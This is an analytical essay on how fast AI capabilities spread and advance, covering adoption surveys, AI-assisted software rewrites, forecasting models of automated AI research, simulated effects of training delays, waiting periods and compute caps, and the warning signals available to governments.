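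That figure could be too low, because a company with fewer chips may also be further behind on the day of each release. It could be too high if Moonshot publishes smaller updates between major releases, as it did with Kimi K2.6 less than three months after K2.5. For open-weight models as a group, the effect also depends on developers outside China. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind on 3 December, and the rule doesn't stop Amazon from improving it.

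## Adoption by businesses, governments and the public

Once a model is on sale, people still have to find uses for it, learn when to trust it and adapt their work to it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this adoption lag to matter far more than the speed of AI research. The main evidence comes from surveys of how widely workers and businesses use AI. A few very fast software projects also suggest how soon companies could turn a new model into products.

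### The case for slow adoption

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. An AI company can deploy a new ability to hundreds of millions of people at once by updating its chatbot. Diffusion depends on how many of them use the ability, how often and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan told the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly that this figure was for the free version, and that fewer than 7% of paying users chose one.

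Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main obstacles, including safety, lie outside the models, so better models would not remove them. Epic, which makes hospital record systems, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, according to their original essay, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

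Slow adoption may also slow invention. Narayanan argues that developers have already used what AI can learn from the internet, so it now has to learn by doing. The chess program AlphaZero became better than any human after three hours of playing against itself. But a self-driving car has to practise on real roads, where mistakes can kill people, so its developers can expand their tests only gradually.

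AI may also speed up parts of a job that aren't causing the delays. Earlier computer systems have already removed many of the easy delays, and those that remain often come from regulation or other outside constraints. In law, competition can cancel out the time saved, because if both sides in a lawsuit can write motions in half the time, they may file twice as many.

The main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and gained little. Later, engineers gave every machine its own motor. As *AI's three stage revolution* explains, they could then arrange the machines to suit the flow of materials.

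Electric motors took about 40 years from the opening of the first central power stations to supply half the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David, whose 1990 paper is the subject of *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, found that their share was still less than 5% in 1899, almost two decades after those stations opened.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because a factory owner had to buy motors and often put up a new building, whereas an office worker can open a new AI model on an old computer. But managers also had to work out a new way of running a factory, and cheap access to AI doesn't remove the need to reorganize work. Narayanan gives the example of business software, where AI could let developers write separate programs for each client, or even each team, instead of making thousands of clients adapt to one product. He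 expects this change to take decades.

Generative AI reached people faster than the personal computer. About 40% of American adults used it within two years of the first mass-market product, while PCs took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that PCs cost far more and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each.

### Replies to the argument

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that the boldest adopters set the pace of deployment, not the most cautious. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can ask ChatGPT about a patient today. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on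 a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Both figures could be right, because clinical decisions include much more than second opinions.

The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. It has a strong case for focusing on AI companies, because Claude was already writing nearly all of Anthropic's new code when most American employees did not use AI every week.

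Its evidence on governments is weaker. It cites a survey from 2025 or earlier in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Gallup's figure for all American employees in August 2025 was 23%, so the government survey may have over-represented keen users. The American defence department also signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in 2025, but contracts are better evidence of plans than of use.

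In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) instead attributed slow uptake to the models not being good enough. Companies hire people all the time, and he argued that an AI system with human abilities would be easier to take on because it could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes. The firm could also copy a system that had already proved itself, rather than risk hiring the wrong person. Patel thought models still lacked a person's ability to learn on the job.

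If organisations are the limit on adoption, it should stay gradual as models improve, but if model ability is the limit, adoption should jump when a model gains the missing skill.

Neither explanation fits the low use of ChatGPT's reasoning models well. The obstacle was the product's design, which OpenAI could fix in a single update. Narayanan blamed the low use on the time people need to change their habits. But when OpenAI released GPT-5, it made ChatGPT choose automatically when to reason, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. The ability had existed for almost a year, and users had not learned anything new.

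Companies can also replace one model with another quickly. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that almost all paid use of Anthropic's models on the marketplace OpenRouter moves to the latest one within two months, largely because new models plug into existing software. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so banks and hospitals are probably slower. Even so, a company that spent two years fitting its first model into its work may need only weeks to start using the next one. Delays in adopting AI in its early years could therefore overstate how long later abilities will take to spread.

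In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, the two camps agree that AI will spread fairly gradually until someone builds "strong AGI", defined roughly as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them. They also agree that its arrival within a decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory could build it without long practice in the real world.

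The signatories also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own. That forecast failed in mathematics within a year, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. However, surveys taken since the statement still show gradual adoption.

### What the surveys measure

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Until October 2025, it asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover any business function, so a bakery that used AI only to write job advertisements could now answer yes. The change almost doubled the reported share of firms using AI, according to TechInformed.

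*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) found that, under the new wording, between 17% and 20% of firms reported using AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% did. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports that a quarter of all firms were using AI by December, as were more than 60% of computing and publishing firms.

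The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. In early 2025, about 9% expected to, and about the same share were using it at the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In the surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, 20–23% expected to use it, slightly less than the share that later did. Firms' expectations were less accurate earlier on, when adoption was first lower than expected and then higher. The survey answers could give governments a few months' notice of wider use, but not of what firms will use AI for.

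Gallup surveys employees instead of businesses, using large random samples from its own panel. The figures below come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Gallup survey | Use AI at work at least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
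| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Daily use has risen steadily, by about six percentage points a year, even though the models improved enormously over this period. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than Patel's, but Patel could reply that models still can't learn on the job as people do. Rationing of access may also have held back some of the heaviest users. Averages can hide faster change in particular industries. In August 2026, 44% of technology employees used AI daily, compared with 8–17% in seven of the ten industries Gallup tracks.

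People who use AI at work may use it for only a small part of their working time. In May 2026, 45.2% of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for work, but it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours, according to *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). If users work a 40-hour week, this is about five and a half hours a week each. The estimated time saved was 2.2% of all working hours, or about two hours a week per user.

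The share of working hours spent using AI was between 0.5% and 3.5% in August 2024, so it grew at least 1.8-fold over the next 21 months. At that minimum rate, it would reach half of all working hours in mid-2032. If the 2024 share was 2%, the middle of the range, growth was faster and the share would reach half in mid-2029. Both dates may be too early, because growth usually slows as a technology spreads, but they are still much sooner than "decades". However, a workforce could use AI for half its hours without having reorganised its work.

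### Why the measures diverge

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau, late 2026 | firms that use AI in any business function | 25% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | employees who use AI at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | employees who use AI daily | 16% |
| Nordqvist, May 2026 | working hours that involve generative AI | 6.3% |
| McKinsey, August 2026 | companies that report any effect on operating profit | 37% |

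Most firms are small, which explains much of the gap between the AI adoption rates of firms and workers. Suppose that, of ten firms, one has 410 employees and the other nine have ten each. If only the large firm uses AI, 10% of firms use it, but 82% of workers work for a firm that does. If a third of the large firm's staff use AI themselves, 27% of all workers do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

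At about the same time, 41% of workers reported using generative AI for work, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). If the surveys are comparable, at least 9% of all workers were using AI at firms that reported no use. Managers may not have known about this use or may not have thought it worth counting. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* likewise argues that business surveys differ mostly because of how they measure adoption.

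The same confusion can arise within a single survey. In August 2026, 49% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI. On its page, Gallup also describes this as 49% of organisations, which is wrong because the survey samples employees, so a company with 10,000 of them has far more chances to appear than one with ten.

McKinsey's figure for the share of companies where AI has had any effect on profit comes from *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of managers. It is higher than the share of firms that use AI at all in Census data, so McKinsey's respondents clearly aren't typical of American firms. The trend is more informative than the level. McKinsey's share stayed flat while use of AI at work kept rising.

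A common explanation is that individuals benefit before organisations do. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in how much they collaborate. Gallup also found that 65% of employees in organisations with AI thought it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked. These figures overstate the contrast, because the 65% includes mildly positive answers while the 14% includes only strong agreement. Only 17% called the effect on their productivity "extremely positive", which is close to the 14%.

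AI companies' own user counts are much higher because they cover the whole world and include personal use. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from over 800 million a year earlier. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (PPC Land, 2026). The two figures can't be compared directly, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but not as a weekly user in most weeks.

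Early user counts can also mislead. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, much faster than Netflix or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Netflix required a subscription and Spotify at first required an invitation. ChatGPT apparently took about another year to reach 200 million users, which the chart leaves out.

### Mathematicians, hurricane forecasters and robotaxis

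Adoption has been very fast in mathematics. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. That is 21 percentage points in four months, compared with about six points a year for daily use among American employees. Some of the increase may come from mathematicians becoming more open about using AI, and only 6% of the August preprints credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

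Patel's explanation predicts this kind of jump. The models had become good enough to help with research, and a mathematician needs little more than an internet connection to use one. Nobody has to redesign a department or change a law, and an error in a proof harms no one while the author checks it.

The US National Hurricane Center also adopted AI quickly, although lives depend on its forecasts. It has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026). DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The center already compared the output of several models, so it could add another without changing how it worked. Forecasters can also see within days which model was right about a storm, so they learn quickly how far to trust a new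 one.

Forecasters still don't simply follow the best model. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead, according to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). Copying the model would have improved the center's forecasts of those paths, but the center could not have known this in advance. One badly wrong forecast could also lead to more deaths than a slightly better average would prevent.

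Robotaxis have spread much more slowly. Google began its self-driving project, now Waymo, in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. California did not allow Waymo to charge for driverless rides 24 hours a day in San Francisco until August 2023. The state requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and carrying the public. In the spring of 2025, Second Thoughts noted that Waymo still did not offer rides on freeways or in snow.

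The AI Futures Project argues that self-driving cars have spread slowly because of the way current AI learns. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a system that learned as efficiently would need far less time on the road. Testing would be shorter, but a company would still have to persuade regulators and build and maintain a fleet, whereas a chatbot can gain a million users without any new vehicles.

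### Rewriting software with AI

AI seems best placed to speed up the stage of building the product, because much of that work is programming. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. Claude, supervised by one engineer, converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than a person could read carefully.

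GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer did most of the work with a team's support and the AI bill was about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two. On that estimate, AI made it 3.4 to 6.9 times as fast.

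A speed-up of this size could change which step limits deployment. In the invented example at the start, a company waited 12 months for chips and then spent six months building its product. If the product work were 3.4 to 6.9 times as fast, it would take one to two months, and deployment would come in month 13 or 14 instead of month 18, with almost all of the remaining wait being for chips.

These two projects are probably not typical, because engineers rarely publicize the rewrites they abandon. Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot, so both companies benefit from impressive stories about AI coding. GitHub's speed-up also depends on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI, and METR's first trial found that developers could be badly wrong in such estimates.

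Rewriting an existing program is also an unusually good task for AI, because the old program already shows what the new one should do, and engineers can run both and compare the results. A team building a new product for a hospital first has to find out what the staff need, and the staff may disagree or not know. The hospital would also have to train its staff and decide who is responsible when the software makes a mistake, whereas Bun's and Copilot's users did not have to reorganise their work around the new code.

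## Interviews and forecasting models

Adoption surveys cover only what has already happened, so analysts have interviewed AI researchers and built forecasting models to work out what would limit progress if AI systems did most of the research. Most of this evidence concerns when a laboratory would have a new ability for its own use, not when that ability would be released to the public or widely used.

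### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replaced each person at their company. The company would have 900 times as much research labour. Its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the recent rate, and it would have extra chips to run the copies.

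Most of the five expected the running time of experiments to become the main limit. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so extra labour would not speed things up enormously. Even so, they expected AI progress to be roughly 2 to 20 times as fast as it was at the time.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Progress over a longer period | Implied pace |
|---|---|---|---|
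| 1 | 1.5× | 10 years' progress in 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5× |
| 2 | 2 to 10× | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3× |
| 3 | 8 to 11×, possibly far more | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 20× |
| 4 | 10× | 10 years' progress in 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3× |
| 5 | no estimate | 10 years' progress in 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10× |

The fourth researcher expected the first three years' worth of progress to take under four months and the pace to drop after that. The fifth expected the pace to rise over time. With Greenblatt's exponents, the Cobb-Douglas formula makes algorithmic progress 42 times as fast with this much labour. Even the researchers' highest answer was lower, which suggests that they expected compute to limit progress more than the formula does.

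The researchers disagreed most about how much more a company could learn from the same chips. The third researcher thought that allocating staff and chips better could speed up a project 10 to 100 times, while the fifth estimated a gain of 5%. Several expected coding help to matter most for small experiments, which take longer to program than to run. But some methods only work on large models. One researcher suggested that training a model on human ratings of its answers might not improve GPT-2, although it works well on GPT-4.

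The interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional networks and spoke to them in March 2024, before reasoning models or capable coding agents existed. The scenario also favours compute as the answer, because if labour rises 900-fold and the supply of chips doesn't change, any remaining delay almost has to come from compute. The researchers' estimates of the speed-up, which differed tenfold, are therefore more informative than their choice of bottleneck.

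In CSET's survey of more than 400 AI researchers, published in 2023, respondents by contrast tended to see talent, not compute, as the main constraint on their work. CSET surveyed the field broadly, whereas the five people Forethought interviewed had all worked at leading companies. The survey is also too old to be much of a guide to research in which AI agents do the coding.

OpenAI has since asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep using frontier AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. If those losses are equally bad, a given percentage of compute is worth more to these researchers than the same percentage of staff. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, compute's exponent would be about 1.4 times headcount's.

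Tadepalli also uses the answers to estimate how much AI speeds up each researcher. With Greenblatt's exponents, the labour gain that would make up for losing 30% of compute is:

(1 ÷ 0.7)^(0.45 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 1.3

This is far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report informally. Losing a third of one's chips is hard to imagine, so the OpenAI answers may be poor guesses too. But a trade-off question at least makes people weigh AI's help against something they value.

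### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how a leading AI company would automate its own research. Its inputs include the company's compute and the size of its human workforce, both projected years ahead. The simulation then repeats a loop. AI systems take over some of the coding, which lets the company run more experiments, up to a limit set by its experiment compute. The value of those experiments depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and of selecting and interpreting experiments:

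research effort = research taste × experiments completed

Research effort improves the company's software, but each improvement takes more effort than the last, as in Jones's equation. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, which makes the next AI system better at coding and research taste, and the loop starts again.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | replace the company's entire coding staff |
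| Superhuman AI Researcher | automate all AI research, with taste equal to the best human researcher's |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | outperform the best humans by twice the margin between them and the median professional |

Experiment compute matters more in this model as AI takes over the coding. Once coding is fully automated, further improvements in coding add little because the company has no spare chips to run more experiments. A lasting acceleration then depends mainly on research taste. In the median case, taste alone isn't enough to sustain it, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

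Comparing this model with its predecessor from the *AI 2027* scenario gives a rough idea of how much each limit matters. With one forecaster's median settings, the newer model put superhuman coding in December 2031, about five years later than the old one. Adding experiment compute as an input accounted for about one of those years, and projecting slower growth in compute and staff accounted for another. Assuming that AI contributes less before it can do all the coding accounted for two more. The AI Futures Project warns that data support only some of the model's settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

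### Simulated delays

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week training delay and a 14-day waiting period, which gave forecasters specific measures to simulate. The company had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

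*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) applies the AI Futures Project's model to these policies. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model to see how waiting periods would affect when superintelligence arrives. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research.

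| Policy | Event delayed | Median or estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pre-training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
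| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on capabilities research compute from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | about a year | Larsen and Dean |

The late training run has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments with help from its current models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. Better software also accounts for most of the progress in most of the project's simulations, so the start date of one run matters less. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

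A waiting period has a larger effect because it slows every round of the loop. Research still continues during the wait, since staff can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines that six more generations of Claude would reach a critical level of ability. If all research stopped for 14 days each time, the total delay would be 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37 days.

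For short waiting periods, a simplified version of the loop gives a rough rule for the delay:

delay ≈ waiting period × ln(research speed at the milestone ÷ research speed at the start)

The delay is about one waiting period if AI makes research 2.7 times as fast between the start of the policy and the milestone, and about two if it makes research 7.4 times as fast. The same 14-day wait therefore delays one milestone by two weeks and a later one by four. AI has sped up research more by the later milestone, so using a slightly older model slows progress more. Gould and Bostock get longer delays than Lifland because they measured the delay to superintelligence, the last milestone.

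Longer waits add less delay than the rule predicts. A 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as a 14-day wait, but the simulated delay is only 3.4 times as long. A likely reason is that the company keeps adding chips while it waits, which makes up some of the lost time.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a developer should file a digital fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor, then use the model only for safety tests until a waiting period ends. The developer could continue to train the model during that time. Stopping training would delay progress more at first, but researchers would keep finding better methods, and the developer could make a larger jump when training resumed.

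The cap has the largest effect because it covers experiments, the training of more capable models and the AI agents that help with both. In an example from Larsen and Dean, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute. A cap of 15% would leave it with less than a quarter of its former supply. The AI Futures model projects that compute will grow about 2.8-fold a year, according to ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*. At that rate, the company would get back to its old amount after:

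ln(64 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(2.8) ≈ 1.4 years

Its research compute would rise along the same path, about 17 months late. The estimated delay of a year is somewhat shorter, which makes sense because the cap doesn't take away existing staff or methods. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, note that a cap slows research immediately while waiting periods have a greater effect in the long run, and they would ideally combine the two.

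These results suggest that research compute is a much tighter limit than the start date of the next training run. But the model's designers made the number of experiments depend on compute, so the simulations can only show how large the effect would be if that assumption were right. In his estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland also assumed that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. A real rule would probably apply only to larger improvements and so cause less delay.

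### One company's delay and the field's delay

Amodei, by contrast, calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

This is consistent with Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days. Amodei compares the delay with the gaps between companies, while Lifland estimates how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Anthropic could release its next model six weeks late and lose customers to a rival, but reach automated research only days later than planned, because the model would benefit from six more weeks of research.

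Delaying one company also delays the field by less, because its rivals keep going. Suppose one company would reach a new ability on 1 June and its closest rival on 1 July. If the first company loses six weeks, it gets there in mid-July, and the rival is first. The world has the ability one month later than it otherwise would have, not six weeks later:

delay to the field = min(delay to the leading company, its lead over the next company)

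If the delayed company was already behind, the field isn't delayed. The formula assumes that rivals don't change their plans, but they might slow down in response or speed up to take advantage. It also leaves out what rivals can learn from the leader. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing all American companies would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

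The announcement may have delayed even Anthropic by less than six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pre-training some new models and would have spent the next few weeks on post-training anyway.

### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker take compute's importance much further in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute have both grown at steady exponential rates. With compute as the only research input, their main model then gives a simple result:

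growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute

Both rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so compute growth halves when it slows from quadrupling to doubling every year. METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months. If compute growth halved, they would double every 14 months.

To estimate future compute, the researchers used OpenAI's own spending projections, reported in the press in September 2025, in which growth slows around 2028. AI systems would then reach a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. For example, if growth halves, a milestone that would have come two years after the slowdown began comes four years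 after it instead.

The researchers' theory predicts that each 1% increase in training compute lengthens the time horizon by a fixed percentage. They checked this against models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, though the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. In a version of the forecast that allows for this levelling off, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon rises from two years to seven.

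The researchers also added human staff as a second research input. Halving the growth of compute then reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. This calculation assumes OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, so it doesn't cover the case that matters most in the AI Futures model, where AI systems increase research labour much faster than a company could by hiring people.

The paper assumes there will be no intelligence explosion, so the long delays it forecasts are not evidence against one. It forecasts what would happen if AI did little to speed up research and compute growth slowed as projected. So far, neither condition clearly holds. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research, and spending on compute was still growing rapidly in late 2026.

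### Forecasts in November 2026

METR's assessment also surprised the AI Futures Project. By its reading, AI had made overall progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive forecast from the project's model gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

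They checked the model with several simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gains gives mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it appears, because much of the evidence comes from the same company over the same short period. If Anthropic's recent acceleration is partly a one-off jump, most of these methods will give dates that are too early.

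Small changes to the AI Futures model can also move its dates by years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the setting for whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last could move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The model's forecasters have since tried to rely less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate when AI could replace human programmers. One extends the trend in how much AI speeds up coding, and the other uses AI companies' revenue.

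ronbodkin changed a different assumption, about how AI learns research taste. A laboratory can quickly measure whether a method that works in a small experiment also works at full scale, so AI should improve rapidly at predicting this. It is harder to measure whether a higher test score makes a model more useful in the real world. ronbodkin assumed that AI's judgement on this second question improves only a sixth as fast. Top-Expert-Dominating AI then arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. Compute grows just as fast in both versions, so the 20-month difference comes entirely from a guess about judgement.

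Tadepalli makes a related objection, that the AI Futures model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI as more of the same kind of progress. To match experts outside AI research, though, developers may need data from laboratories, hospitals or courts, and collecting it could take years. METR studied only AI research, so its findings can't show whether that step will be quick. If Tadepalli is right, a company could automate its own research long before its models could do most other expert work.

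Dwarkesh Patel also brought forward his forecast for superintelligence in November. Earlier in the year, he had expected it to take at least most of a decade. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects it by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and cites AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason.

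The researcher Ege Erdil generally expects slower progress, and Patel's argument from mathematics is compatible with that view. Rapid progress in mathematics is good evidence that AI systems can come up with ideas, but weaker evidence that a laboratory could test them as quickly, because AI agents can check a proof without running experiments.

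## How much warning governments would get

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability can differ by years, so governments also need signals they can observe themselves. Warning time is the time between a signal a government could act on and the event it needs to prepare for, so it depends on the event as well as the signal. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai released a comparable open-weight model about five months later. A government preparing for criminals to gain Mythos Preview's ability to attack software therefore had about five months' warning. But the announcement gave no warning of first use inside Anthropic, where staff had been using the first version of Mythos since 24 February, at least five weeks earlier, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on AI policy.

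Four kinds of signal could give a government some warning:

| Signal | How early it comes | How specific it is | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip orders and data-centre construction | one to three years before a large site opens | shows the amount of compute, not its purpose | chip makers, power companies, planning officials |
| Trends in test scores | months to years before an ability arrives | shows general ability, often with errors of several months | anyone, but mostly for released models |
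| Tests before release | days to weeks before release | shows what one model can do | the developer and its chosen testers |
| Incidents | after a harmful act, but perhaps before a worse one | shows one actual failure | usually the developer, sometimes the victim |

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need land, chips and a lot of electricity. But the same building could train a new model, run experiments or serve customers, and when construction starts, its owner may not have decided which. The world's AI computing capacity also more than doubles every year, so one more large order is weak evidence of when a particular ability will arrive. A developer can also rent chips almost immediately, in which case the cloud company may be the only outsider that knows.

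### Why years of secret training are unlikely

A government might worry that someone will train a model in secret for years and then surprise everybody. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argue that this would be a poor use of chips. A developer that waits can start with better hardware and methods, but one that waits too long has too little time left to train. For a fixed budget and deadline, the trade-off is:

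effective compute = e^(g × start) × (deadline − start)

A training run gives the best result when it lasts 1/g years, where g is the combined growth rate of hardware and methods on a logarithmic scale. Sevilla and colleagues estimate g at 0.281 if only hardware improves, which makes the longest sensible run about 3.6 years. Including better algorithms raises g to 0.822 and shortens the run to 1.2 years. Growing budgets shorten it further, to 6.5 months if the developer can't add chips during the run and 10.2 months if it can.

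Epoch AI later updated the estimate, assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold:

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The uncertainty in those rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, the limit falls to 5.7 months.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model two years from now, and let one unit be the work that today's chips and methods can do in a year. A 24-month run that starts today does two units of work. A run that starts after 15.4 months and lasts 8.6 months does 4.3 units for the same money, because it uses the better chips and methods available by then. With a three-year deadline, starting late yields almost six times as much work as training throughout. A rival could therefore overtake a long secret run by starting in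 its final months.

Training runs for frontier language models have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI expects them to reach their maximum length around May 2027, though this could happen any time from August 2025 to September 2029. Developers that still wanted faster growth in compute would then have to use more chips at once, which would probably mean more construction that governments could see.

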